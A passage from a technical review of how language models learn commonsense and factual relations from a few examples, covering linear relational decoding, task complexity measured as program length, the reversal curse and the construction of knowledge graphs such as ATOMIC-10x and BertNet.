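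The researchers also tested whether a model can hold a fact while giving a different answer. They told GPT-J twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then had it complete the sentence a third time. Over 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model's first choice was correct 2% of the time. The formula, applied to the representation of the last "England", gave the correct answer 54% of the time. A wrong output therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, and neither does a low zero-shot score on ATOMIC 2020.

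The evidence on commonsense relations is limited, however. The eight relations have 374 triples in total, and the main test used only the roughly 219 that GPT-J already got right. The formula also predicts only the first word of an answer, which is enough for "yellow" but not for an xWant tail such as "to take voice lessons".

Follow-up studies support the idea that the answer is often part of the head's representation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found that a linear readout becomes more accurate through the layers and peaks at about 75% of the network's depth. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues tried to explain why the formula works for some relations and not others. On OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the formula matched the model's answer for the capital city of 87.5% of countries,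 but for the father of only 7.5% of people.

The researchers built a readout from the phrase "is known for", which doesn't mention any particular relation, and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with how well each relation's own formula worked. A country's representation seems to yield its capital through this readout, while a person's rarely yields their father. All the heads were names, mainly of people, places and companies, so the study can't show whether a nail's representation contains "wall" in the same way.

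A model may also represent relations more coarsely than a knowledge graph does. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the formula for each relation to the heads of every other relation. Many formulas were interchangeable. The one for the color of a fruit's outside did about as well on the color of its inside, although both matched only about 30% of answers. The formulas for the gender people associate with an occupation, a degree or a character trait could also replace one another. Christ and colleagues conclude that the formulas extract general properties, such as color, gender or country, rather than specific relations.

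So the examples could still teach something. A model may have a general idea of place but no separate relation for "where one is likely to find it", as opposed to "where people use it" or "where it comes from". Three well-chosen triples could narrow that general idea to the intended relation. The model would then have learned a little from the examples, an outcome between the interface hypothesis and its rival.

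### How much information does adaptation take?

A similar debate concerns language models in general. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Supporters point out that fine-tuning can work with about a thousand examples or by training fewer than 1% as many parameters as the model has, and that a good prompt sometimes makes it unnecessary. Critics have objected that nobody has defined "knowledge" or "superficial".

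Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define both in terms of program length. Suppose a program has access to a pretrained model θ and has to reach a score of at least δ on a task *T*. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program that manages it:

*C*(*T*_δ | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score of *P* with access to θ ≥ δ }.

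The hypothesis is that many tasks would need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it. The difference in length is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

No method can find the shortest program for certain, but any program that works gives an upper limit on the shortest length. The researchers built some programs that contained a compressed prompt, some that contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and some that contained a small set of new parameters. They counted the script and everything stored in it toward a program's length, but not the model or standard Python libraries.

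On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the BLEU score of the 7-billion-parameter version from 22.6 to 34.4. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, training examples at medium lengths, and new parameters only among the longest. The three arguments for the hypothesis therefore apply at different program lengths and are compatible.

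Some critics found that performance keeps improving with much more fine-tuning and took this as evidence against the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the target score. A short program may be enough to reach 70% even if reaching 90% takes much more information, and the definition allows for both. Another group found that training only a model's output layer is not enough for mathematical reasoning and concluded that such reasoning is not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that this method produces programs that are neither short nor accurate, so its failure doesn't rule out a short program of another kind. They see no reason to count knowledge only if a linear output layer can extract it.

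The study also separates having an ability from having easy access to it. With random parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never got above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, the best score after pretraining took a program of about 6 gigabytes, which is too large to call superficial. After the developers' own further training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either model's score. However, both developers had included training data for GSM8K at that stage, which may explain part of the effect.

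The same measure gives a rough idea of what the commonsense examples contribute. At about 60 characters per sentence, the 69 triples in the T5 experiment take up about 4 kilobytes. A program containing them and a short training script reaches an accept rate of 75.7%. The full training set takes up about 65 megabytes and raises the accept rate by another 10.7 points. Both sizes are upper limits, since the triples could be compressed and other programs might do better.

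Four kilobytes is far too little to hold facts about the thousands of heads in the test, so most of the knowledge must already be in T5. But it is more than enough to describe a relation. For example, "The place where people usually find this thing" takes fewer than 50 characters. A short program therefore rules out the examples as the source of the facts, but the model could still be learning the relation itself from them.

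A better test would be to fine-tune T5 on the same 69 triples after shuffling the tails within each relation, so that "nail" is paired with "casino" and "gambler" with "wall". Da and colleagues shuffled the templates, which greatly lowered the scores, but kept each tail with its own head. If raters still accepted nearly as many of the model's answers as before, the model could not have needed the correct pairs to learn the relation. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning on wrong answers also trains a model to give them.

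## Does the learning carry over to new subjects, new answers and new relations?

Examples are useful only if a model can apply them to cases they don't cover, which may have a new subject (head), a new answer (tail) or a new relation. Suppose a model has trained on (wrench, AtLocation, garage) and (bread, AtLocation, pantry). If asked where to find a hammer, it faces a new head but can reuse a tail it has seen, "garage". If asked where to find a nail, it also needs a new tail when the expected answer is "wall". A question about what bread is made of involves a new relation, MadeUpOf.

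The accept rates for T5 already show that learning from a few examples carries over to new heads, since the training and test parts of ATOMIC 2020 share no heads. Wang, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) looked at heads, tails and relations separately in *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?*

### New heads and new tails

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on three graphs: ATOMIC, TupleKB and a 100,000-triple part of ConceptNet. TupleKB contains scientific facts, such as (salt, dissolve in, water), that a program extracted from text. The researchers split each graph so that no test head appeared in training, and compared five ways of using the model. In two, they left its parameters unchanged and gave it either no examples or one solved example, the most similar to the question among those with the same relation. The other three were ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning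 with a similar example added to every input, and adapter tuning, which trains small extra networks inside the model without changing its original parameters. The table gives METEOR scores.

| Method | ConceptNet | TupleKB | ATOMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 5.1 | 2.6 | 14.2 |
| One example in the input | 7.9 | 8.7 | 15.7 |
| Adapter tuning | 17.4 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 17.8 | 21.5 | 29.1 |
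| Fine-tuning with an example in the input | 18.0 | 26.2 | 28.9 |

Training on a graph greatly improved the answers for new heads, and the training method made little difference except on TupleKB. Training on all three graphs at once changed every METEOR score by less than one point, so the model could learn several sets of relations together. But the study has no matching test with familiar heads, so it can't show how much accuracy a model loses when the head is new.

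New tails were much harder. Wang and colleagues divided the test triples by whether the tail occurred anywhere in the training set, and every trained model did much better on the familiar tails. They then removed some or all of the training triples that shared a tail with the test set. Scores fell on the familiar tails and stayed about the same on the new ones, so the model had mostly learned to connect new heads to tails it had already seen. Familiar tails may also be easier to begin with, but that can't explain a drop on the same test triples. The smaller training set is an unlikely cause, since it should have hurt the new tails too.

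T5 with three examples per relation can't work this way, because it saw at most 69 tails in fine-tuning. Nearly every good answer in the test was new to it, yet raters accepted 75.7% of what it wrote. Scoring probably explains part of the contrast with the fully trained model. Tails that occur in both training and test are phrases that the graph's contributors use repeatedly, while new tails are often one-off wordings that even a good model would rarely match. Training on tens of thousands of triples may also bias a model towards common answers. If so, full training causes part of the weakness with new tails, which should be smaller with few examples. This comparison can't confirm that, because the two models also differ in size and design.

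### New relations

To test transfer to new relations, Da and colleagues set aside six of the 23 relations in ATOMIC 2020 and trained T5 on all the training triples for the other 17. They then trained it on up to 300 examples of each of the six and compared it with a T5 trained only on those examples. Both models used templates because a separate symbol for each relation would have made transfer between relations harder.

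The extra training greatly improved the scores when the model had no examples of the six relations, but made no difference once it had more than about 30. The lack of improvement surprised the researchers, since the other 17 relations had given the model many different heads to learn from. They concluded that the best way to improve a model's grasp of a new relation is to write examples of it, even if only a few.

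The gain without examples may have little to do with the six relations themselves, since a model can learn the general style of ATOMIC 2020's tails from any relation, as the interface hypothesis would predict. How new the six relations were also depends on which ones the researchers set aside. If oWant was among the 17, for instance, xWant would hardly have been new.

Wang and colleagues found no transfer between commonsense graphs. They trained GPT-2 XL on two of three graphs, then fine-tuned it on the third with 1%, 20%, 50% or all of its training triples. The earlier training didn't help at any size, and it made the results worse with adapter tuning. They concluded that language models can't use what they learn from one commonsense graph to learn another with less data.

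The two results seem to conflict, but even the smallest samples in the second experiment could contain many examples of a relation. One percent of the ATOMIC training set is 5,780 triples, or 642 for each of its nine relations, and Da and colleagues would not have expected a benefit with that many either. The other two samples had fewer examples per relation. One percent of ConceptNet's training set is 798 triples, or about 23 for each of its roughly 35 relations. One percent of TupleKB's is 987 triples, spread over so many relations (verb phrases such as "dissolve in") that the average is well below 30. Da and colleagues would have expected some benefit on these two graphs. However, a random sample contains many more triples for common relations than for rare ones, so the most common relations may have had more than 30 even there.

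Wang and colleagues also never tested the third graph with no examples, which is where Da and colleagues found the largest gain. Their transfer was also harder, because a model that moves from ATOMIC to TupleKB has to switch from people's wishes and reactions to facts such as salt dissolving in water, with tails in a different style. Da and colleagues' six held-out relations came from the same graph as the other 17. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Training on an existing graph can replace the first few examples of a new relation when the relation resembles those in the graph, but about 30 new triples help just as much.

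### Recognizing a relation without training on it

Recognizing a new relation may be easier than writing tails for it. *RelBERT* (Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert, 2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa to turn a pair of words into a vector representing their relation. Pairs with the same relation, such as (wing, air) and (flipper, water), should get similar vectors. The training set had 89 relations with about 15 pairs each, although ten were broad categories that reused the pairs of narrower ones.

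For a pair with vector *a*, another pair with the same relation and vector *p*, and pairs with other relations and vectors *n*, training minimizes

*L* = −log [ exp(cos(*a*, *p*)/τ) / ( exp(cos(*a*, *p*)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(*a*, *n*)/τ) ) ].

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and τ, which was 0.5, controls how sharply the formula separates similar from dissimilar pairs. With only one *n*, the loss is 0.18 if cos(*a*, *p*) is 0.9 and cos(*a*, *n*) is 0.1, and 1.78 if the two values are swapped. Training moves the vectors to reduce the loss.

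Ushio and colleagues then gave the model analogy questions, in which it had to find the pair related in the same way as a given pair. It did well on kinds of relation that were absent from the training set. The smaller version scored 80.3% on grammatical pairs such as "neat" and "neater", compared with 25% for random choice, and 66.7% on named people, places and organizations, compared with 2.1% for random choice. Training on other relations between names raised the 66.7% score to 83.6%.

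The researchers also removed one kind of relation at a time from the training set and tested whether the vectors could still be used to identify it. These are the F1 scores on CogALexV, one of their five test sets:

| Relation | Relation in training set | Relation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym (hot, cold) | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Whole and part (car, wheel) | 64.5 | 70.3 |
| Category and member (animal, dog) | 59.3 | 56.2 |
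| Synonym (couch, sofa) | 45.4 | 42.2 |

The antonym score fell by 7.7 points, although Ushio and colleagues describe the losses as at most a few points. Some of that drop is probably due to chance or to having less data in general, because removing synonyms instead lowered the antonym score by 4.9 points.

This test is also easier than it looks. The model that produced the vectors had not trained on the relation, but a second network then learned to classify the vectors from labelled pairs, including between 163 and 255 pairs of each relation in the table. The result shows that the vectors still contain information about a relation left out of the first model's training, but not that a model can handle the relation without any examples.

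Ushio and colleagues also trained the model on 28 ConceptNet relations with an average of about 21,000 pairs each. It averaged 47.4% on the analogy questions, compared with 59.0% after training on the 89 relations with about 15 pairs each. Even on questions taken from ConceptNet, the model did better after training on the smaller set (39.8% against 22.7%). This may be because the smaller set covers more relations, but its pairs were also chosen as especially typical examples, which could have helped just as much.

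### Relations that follow from other relations

Sometimes a new relation follows from an old one. A person who knows that nails are often in walls can also say what one might find in a wall. But language models fine-tuned on statements that run from A to B often can't answer questions that run from B to A. Researchers call this the reversal curse.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* tests Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on this and on other simple inferences. The facts are all invented, so the model can't have learned the answers in pretraining. For each test, the researchers either fine-tuned the model on the facts or placed them in its input.

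| Facts | Question | Which method did better? |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional celebrity's name, followed by a description | Who fits this description? | In-context learning: nearly perfect, while fine-tuning scored almost zero |
| "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Are glon more or less dangerous than femp? | In-context learning, by a smaller margin |
| All glon are yomp; all troff are glon | How are troff and yomp related? | In-context learning, clearly, though fine-tuning beat chance |
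| A made-up encyclopedia of 110 categories | Reversals and two-step inferences | In-context learning, moderately |

The celebrity test shows how fine-tuning fails. In training, the descriptions of some other celebrities came before their names, so those names had been answers. The fine-tuned model always chose one of them, whatever description it was given.

The made-up encyclopedia is closer to commonsense knowledge. The researchers took a real hierarchy of animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". On this test, fine-tuning did better than chance even on reversals, probably because the model could infer the answers from other facts. If eagles have wings and birds have wings, a model can guess that birds include eagles. Facts about nails, walls and hammers are connected in the same way, so the celebrity test may exaggerate the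 problem for commonsense knowledge. But neither method did well on categories for which the model had only one fact, the name of the parent category.

The study addressed this by adding the model's own inferences to the fine-tuning data. The model rewrites each sentence in other forms, including the reversed one. Given the whole training set, it also writes out what follows from each document when combined with the rest. People didn't have to supply any new facts, and fine-tuning then performed nearly as well as in-context learning or better.

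In-context learning did much worse on the celebrities when their names were nonsense words, and in a smaller Gemini model it did worse than fine-tuning on some of the encyclopedia tests.

Later work by some of the same researchers found a limit to the remedy. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of invented facts but added inferences for only one of them. On the other set, the model did no better than after plain fine-tuning. They then trained the model to reason in writing before it answered, rewarding correct answers to questions about the first set. This skill did carry over to the second set, especially for questions that the model could answer by combining several facts.

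Pure reversals remained difficult. When asked who had swum with the Kraken, the reasoning model listed names it had learned, recalled each person's description and stopped when one matched. This produced some correct answers, while plain fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts. But the model often made mistakes when checking what it had recalled, and it still performed well below in-context learning.

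Another way around the problem is to put the original fact back into the input. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 20,000 relations between invented things and 19,800 of their reversals. The models scored close to zero on the 200 held-out reversals, but they answered very well when the input included the document with the forward statement, along with a few irrelevant ones.

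This worked only if the models had learned to use their input. When no training document contained both a statement and its reversal, the model scored only about 12%, even with the right document in its input. The researchers also chose that document, whereas a real system would have to find it.

The wording of the training text also matters. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on family and succession facts about some 500 people from Wikidata, with the names changed. One version of the text named every person in a chain, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left out the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also included single-step facts. The models then had to supply relationships that followed from the training facts.

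| Inference | Middle person named | Middle person left out |
|---|---|---|
| From successor to predecessor, or the reverse | about 1% | 45% |
| From parent's parent to grandparent | about 1% | 73% |

Detkov and Thomson explain the difference with a simplified linear model, in which each person is a vector **x**, each relation is a matrix *M*, and a further matrix *U* turns *M***x** into an answer. If training covers only single steps, every prediction stays the same when each *M* becomes *GM* and *U* becomes *UG*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *G*. Nothing then forces *M*_successor **x** to be the successor's own vector. When the text leaves out the middle person, the model has to apply a second matrix to the result of the first, which encourages that result to match the missing person's vector. Going to the successor and back then returns the starting point:

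*M*_predecessor *M*_successor **x** = **x**.

If this holds for enough people, the two matrices are inverses, and a fact learned in one direction also gives the answer in the other.

The models did not learn to get from parent to child from either wording. This may be because the parents in the data had 2.5 children on average, so going from a person to a parent and back can lead to a sibling. To check this, Detkov and Thomson trained small networks on artificial family trees. When every parent had one child, the networks inferred 99% of the missing links. When one parent in ten had a second child, they inferred 63%, and when at least three quarters did, they inferred 3% or less.

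That is a problem for reversing commonsense relations, which link each item to far more others than family relations do. A nail can be in a wall or a box, and a wall can contain pipes, wires and mice. With a graph of triples, though, a program can easily solve this before training begins by swapping the head and the tail and putting them into a second template, such as "In a wall, you are likely to find a nail".

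These experiments taught the models new facts, whereas few-shot commonsense learning relies mainly on facts from pretraining. Ordinary text mentions nails and walls in both orders, so the reversal curse should be less of a problem for few-shot learning. It matters more when someone fine-tunes a model on a large graph and expects it to handle the reversed relations too.

### Were the relations ever new to the model?

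Perhaps none of the relations in ATOMIC 2020 was new to T5. English has ordinary phrases for where things are, what they are for and what people want, and T5 was pretrained on an enormous amount of English. The pretraining text may also have included the graphs.

Only part of the data could have been in T5's pretraining text. Google released T5 in 2019, a year before Hwang and colleagues published ATOMIC 2020, so that text can't contain the triples that crowdworkers wrote for the new graph, including those for HinderedBy. It could contain ConceptNet and the older ATOMIC, which were already public. For models trained since then, the pretraining text could contain any of these graphs, so a good score on them is weaker evidence of learning.

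A stronger objection is that much of what looked like learning from the examples depended on English phrases the model already understood. With three examples per relation, T5 did far better when a template put the relation into English words than when an embedding represented it.

This doesn't undermine the claim if "new" means new to the graph. A designer who adds a relation can nearly always describe it in English, so it doesn't matter that the model has already learned the phrase. A few examples are enough to start filling in the relation. But the T5 results can't show that a model would learn a relation that English has no ready way to express.

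### Invented and reversed relations

A few studies have used rules that a model can't have seen before. In a side experiment, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* introduces "derivatoids", a made-up operation that resembles taking a derivative. For example, it turns 2^x × sin *x* into sin *x* × 2^x + x^2 × meep *x*. With few examples, in-context learning did better than fine-tuning, and adding more examples to the input hardly changed the in-context score. The models did about as well on new combinations of functions as on ones they had seen. However, the score measures overlap with the correct formula, so a partly wrong answer still gets credit.

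Lampinen and colleagues tested models on invented codes, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. The models could apply a code when its definition was in the input, and they could recite the definitions of codes from training. But without the definition in the input, they failed to apply a code to symbols that had appeared in training only in its definition. A model can evidently store the pairs that make up a relation and still be unable to use them.

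Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) reported in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that language models could also solve letter analogies with the alphabet in an arbitrary new order. Their report came after critics suggested that models solve letter analogies by relying on similar problems in their training text.

None of these tasks requires everyday knowledge. Working out a derivatoid or a scrambled alphabet takes only the input and rules that can be applied mechanically. By contrast, completing a triple with an invented relation would require the model to combine an unfamiliar rule with everyday knowledge, such as facts about nails.

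In the closest test of that kind, *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (2023) gives familiar relations their opposite meaning, as if AtLocation put the place first and the object second. Without examples, every model tested did worse on the reversed relations than on the normal ones. Larger models tended to do better on normal relations but worse on reversed ones, where GPT-4 fell well below random guessing. The paper suggests that larger models have stronger associations from their training text, which override the definition they are given. T5's scores with shuffled templates stayed low even after 30 examples per relation, which fits this explanation. It is therefore better to give a relation with an unusual meaning its own phrase than to redefine a familiar one.

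## Can a whole knowledge graph be built from a few examples?

In the T5 experiments, the heads came from ATOMIC 2020, and the model only had to write tails. Building a new graph also requires finding heads and removing bad triples, which made up about a quarter of what T5 wrote after three examples per relation. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write both heads and tails, then trained a second model to filter the triples. A small model then learns from these triples, which people can read and check first, rather than learning to imitate the large model's probabilities as in ordinary distillation.

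### How GPT-3 wrote 6.46 million triples

The researchers used seven of ATOMIC 2020's 23 relations: xWant, xNeed, xIntent, xReact, xEffect, xAttr (how others see X) and HinderedBy. They built the graph in four steps:

1. They chose 100 varied and well-formed events from ATOMIC 2020, such as "X looks at flowers". Each prompt listed ten of these, drawn at random and numbered, and left number 11 blank. The largest GPT-3 filled in the blanks until there were 165,000 different events.
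2. They wrote a prompt for each relation, with up to ten solved examples. One example for xNeed was "Before Jamie gets a date, Jamie has to ask someone out". They used ordinary names because GPT-3 did better with them than with "PersonX".
3. Curie, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-3, wrote ten tails for every event and relation, nearly 12 million in all.
4. They removed duplicates and fragments, which left 6.46 million triples. This graph is called ATOMIC-10x.

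West and colleagues put the cost at about $6,000, or a tenth of a cent per triple. They estimate that the 609,000 human-written triples for the same relations in ATOMIC 2020 cost about $40,000, or nearly seven cents each.

For some relations, the graph has less variety than its number of triples suggests. Its million xReact triples use only about 2,000 different tails, mostly one or two words for a feeling. The human-written graph has about 12,000 different xReact tails in a sixteenth as many triples. HinderedBy is far more varied, with about 874,000 different tails in a million triples.

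### Training a critic

Crowdworkers accepted 78.5% of a sample from ATOMIC-10x and 86.8% of the human-written triples for the same relations. To close the gap, West and colleagues collected one human judgement on each of 10,000 generated triples. They used 8,000 to train a critic and the rest to tune and test it. The critic was a RoBERTa-large model already trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. It estimates the probability that a triple is acceptable, and they discarded triples below a cutoff. The last column shows the size of each graph multiplied by its accept rate.

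| Graph | Triples | Accept rate | Acceptable triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 0.5 million |
| ATOMIC-10x, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 5.1 million |
| ATOMIC-10x, most lenient cutoff | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 4.5 million |
| ATOMIC-10x, stricter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 4.0 million |
| ATOMIC-10x, stricter still | 3.0 million | 95.3% | 2.9 million |
| ATOMIC-10x, strictest cutoff | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.4 million |

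The strictest critic removes nearly all the bad triples but also discards more than half of the acceptable ones. That is a reasonable trade when a new triple costs a tenth of a cent. After filtering, the share of triples that differed clearly in wording from others about the same event and relation rose from 68% to 80%, so the critic was not keeping only safe, repetitive statements.

The 96.4% figure is for a filtered machine-written graph, but the human-written graph it is compared with was unfiltered. In an appendix, West and colleagues used the same method to evaluate four sources: the human-written graph, GPT-3, GPT-J and a version of T5-11B with extra training in continuing text. For each source, they collected 2,000 judgements, trained a separate critic on 1,400 of them and measured the accuracy of the triples that critic ranked highest.

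| Source | All triples | Best 50% | Best 30% | Best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 84.0 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3 (Curie) | 79.3 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-J | 71.7 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 90.0 |
| T5-11B | 64.7 | 84.7 | 92.2 | 93.3 |

Before filtering, the sources differ by almost 20 points. Among the best 30% of triples, all four score close to 90%, so a free model with a strict critic can replace a paid one if it writes enough triples. GPT-3's perfect score in the last column seems to be based on only about 30 triples. In a separate test with three raters per triple, raters accepted 71.7% of T5-11B's triples before filtering, which is higher than its score in this table and about the same as GPT-J's.

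### A small model that learned from the large one

West and colleagues then trained GPT-2 XL on the graph and tested it on events from ATOMIC 2020 that it had not seen.

| Model | Accept rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, zero-shot | 45.1% |
| GPT-3, examples in the input | 73.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on unfiltered ATOMIC-10x | 78.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on the human-written graph | 81.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on the 4.4 million filtered triples | 82.9% |
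| GPT-2 XL, trained on the 2.5 million filtered triples | 87.5% |

The small model beat GPT-3 by 14.2 points, but most of that lead comes from filtering with the critic, without which the lead is 5.1 points. The researchers didn't test GPT-3 with the critic because the critic might reject every tail for some events. They could have had GPT-3 write ten tails for each event and kept the one the critic ranked highest. That would have been a fairer test of whether the small model had overtaken its teacher.

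GPT-2 XL learned almost nothing when Da and colleagues fine-tuned it directly on three examples per relation. A few examples can apparently still be enough for such a model if a larger model first expands them into a training set.

### From writing to checking

People wrote or selected about 170 examples for ATOMIC-10x, consisting of 100 events and up to ten solved cases for each relation. They also made 10,000 judgements to train the critic, or more than 1,400 per relation. Most of the human labelling had therefore shifted from writing triples to checking them. Measuring the quality of the two graphs took about 12,000 further ratings, which were not used for training.

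Checking a triple costs about half as much as writing one. West and colleagues paid $0.17 per rating form, and the form printed in their paper has five triples, which works out to about three cents a judgement and $340 for all 10,000. Writing cost nearly seven cents a triple. The large saving comes from reuse, since the critic trained on those 10,000 judgements can score all 6.46 million triples. Fewer judgements may be enough for a rougher filter. When the critic was trained on 2,000, the 40% of GPT-3's triples it rated highest were 91.7% accurate, compared with 96.4% for a similar share under the full critic.

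All this checking may have to be repeated for a new relation. West and colleagues say that nothing in their method is specific to the seven relations, but they didn't test the critic on an eighth. One of their experiments gives some idea of what would carry over. They measured average precision, which is higher when a critic ranks acceptable triples above unacceptable ones. Random ranking scored 79.3 and the full critic 94.0. A version that judged the event and the tail separately, without considering how they fit together, scored 87.1.

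About half of the critic's advantage over chance thus comes from spotting phrases that are odd in themselves, such as "PersonX has a fire in the bath". That ability should work for any relation. The other half comes from noticing when the two parts don't fit, which depends on the relation. For example, it makes no sense for X to be wearing a shirt as a result of being unable to find it, but the same pair would be acceptable under HinderedBy, because wearing a shirt makes it hard to lose.

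*NovaCOMET* (West, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, replaced the fixed relations with questions in ordinary English. The researchers wrote ten questions and answers for each of ten situations, and OpenAI's models expanded these into 2.18 million entries for about $377. The entries contain 822,615 different questions, although some of the most common, such as "What time is it?", have little to do with the situation. The researchers also collected 20,000 new judgements for this open format, which would cost about $600 at three cents each, more than generating the entries.

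The resulting critic also worked outside its training data. Among models of roughly similar size, it tied with one other system for the most first and second places on eight commonsense benchmarks, but it was weaker on physical questions, which the generated data covered less well. A critic trained on thousands of different questions is therefore more likely to work on a new relation than one trained on seven relations, but testing whether it does would still require a sample of human judgements on that relation.

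Other researchers have built critics that judge whole statements and so don't need a list of relations. *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation* (2024) used one to filter statements GPT-3 had written to help another model answer questions. Filtering raised average accuracy by about 4%, roughly twice the gain from VERA, an earlier critic of this kind.

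### A relation from one prompt and a few pairs

In *BertNet*, Hao, Tan and colleagues (2022) built graphs without a critic or fine-tuning. Their method takes one prompt, such as "The potential risk of A is B", and two to five example pairs, such as (eating candy, tooth decay). It then searches BERT or a similar model for more pairs. These models have at most about 355 million parameters.

A single prompt may express the relation badly, so the program first collects at least ten. It puts an example pair into the prompt, has GPT-3 paraphrase the sentence and takes the pair out again. To decide how much weight each prompt deserves, it computes a compatibility score between the prompt *p* and each example pair of head *h* and tail *t*:

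*f*(*h*, *t*, *p*) = α log P(*h*, *t* | *p*) + (1 − α) min{ log P(*h* | *p*), log P(*t* | *p*, *h*) },

with α set to 2/3. The first term measures how probable the pair is as a whole, and the second lowers the score if either part is a poor fit. Suppose that one pair has probabilities of 0.1 for the head and 0.1 for the tail, and another has 0.5 and 0.02. Both have a joint probability of 0.01, but the first pair scores −3.8 and the second −4.4, because its tail is unlikely.

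Prompts that fit the example pairs well get larger weights, and the score of a new pair is its weighted average over all the prompts. The program can't compute this score for every possible pair, because RoBERTa has about 50,000 word pieces, which makes 2.5 billion pairs even when the head and tail are one piece each. Instead, the program searches with only the second term of the formula and keeps a list of the best pairs so far. That term is a minimum, so adding a tail can't raise it. If a head alone scores below everything on the list, the program skips all pairs that begin with it. It then ranks the remaining pairs by the full score. With RoBERTa-large, the search takes about an hour per relation on one ordinary graphics card.

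Hao and colleagues tried two sets of new relations. They derived 487 relations automatically from a set of analogy questions, with two example pairs per relation, and wrote 12 by hand, with five pairs per relation. A triple counted as accurate if at least two of three raters called it true.

| Relations | Triples taken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 487 derived automatically | 122,200 | 65.3% |
| 12 written by hand | 2,200 | 81.8% |
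| 12 written by hand | 7,300 | 68.6% |
| 12 written by hand | 23,600 | 58.6% |

Accuracy falls as more triples are added because the program takes the highest-scoring ones first. Of the last 16,300 triples for the hand-written relations, only about 54% were accurate. The 81.8% is not directly comparable with the 75.7% for T5 with three examples per relation, because the test supplied the heads that T5 had to complete. BertNet selects its own heads and can keep just the pairs its model rates most probable, about 180 per relation in the smallest graph.

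The results also vary greatly between relations. These are the ratings for RoBERTa-large with all the prompts and 1,000 triples per relation:

| Relation | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A can do B at C | 97% | 3% |
| A is a place for B | 89% | 7% |
| B is a potential risk of A | 76% | 19% |
| A is an ingredient for B | 71% | 24% |
| A is capable of, but not good at, B | 44% | 21% |
| A prevents B | 40% | 45% |

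"Capable of, but not good at" is a good test because no existing graph has it and few people would write such facts down. The examples included (dog, swim) and (chicken, fly). Raters reached no majority on over a third of the new triples, so they seem to have had trouble with the relation too. Using only the highest-weighted prompt raised the accept rate to 61%, perhaps because some of the paraphrases lost the contrast between being able to do something and doing it well. Across all the relations, though, using several prompts did better (73%) than using only the highest-weighted one (69%) or the researchers' own wording (60%).

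### Graphs from newer models

The closest recent equivalent of ATOMIC-10x is a graph about daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o definitions of five relations and asked it for assertions on 65 subjects, such as what people do at breakfast. In three further rounds, the model filled in the steps between two actions and added what might happen next. Two of the relations are new but closely resemble ATOMIC's xWant and oWant. Removing duplicates and malformed entries left 37,363 assertions in the English version.

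Native speakers judged between 81% (Indonesia) and 97% (England) of the English assertions correct. For assertions in the other four countries' own languages, the range was 71% to 85%. No critic filtered these graphs, yet a larger share of their English assertions was judged correct than in unfiltered ATOMIC-10x, though the relations and raters were different. Correct assertions were often not specific to the country. In the Egyptian graph in Arabic, raters judged 83% of assertions correct but only 13% culturally specific.

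Encyclopedic graphs have grown much larger. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, started from a single name, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. GPT-5.1 listed facts about Bush, then about the names in those facts, and so on for 70 days. A short description of each subject helps the program distinguish the city of Munich from the film of that name. The resulting graph has 38.4 million triples and cost $6,992, about a fiftieth of a cent per triple.

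The model generated 207,633 relations, some as narrow as "distanceToDresden", without being given a list of relations or a set of solved triples for each one. This is a good way to find out what knowledge a model contains, but it doesn't help someone who wants to fill in one particular relation.

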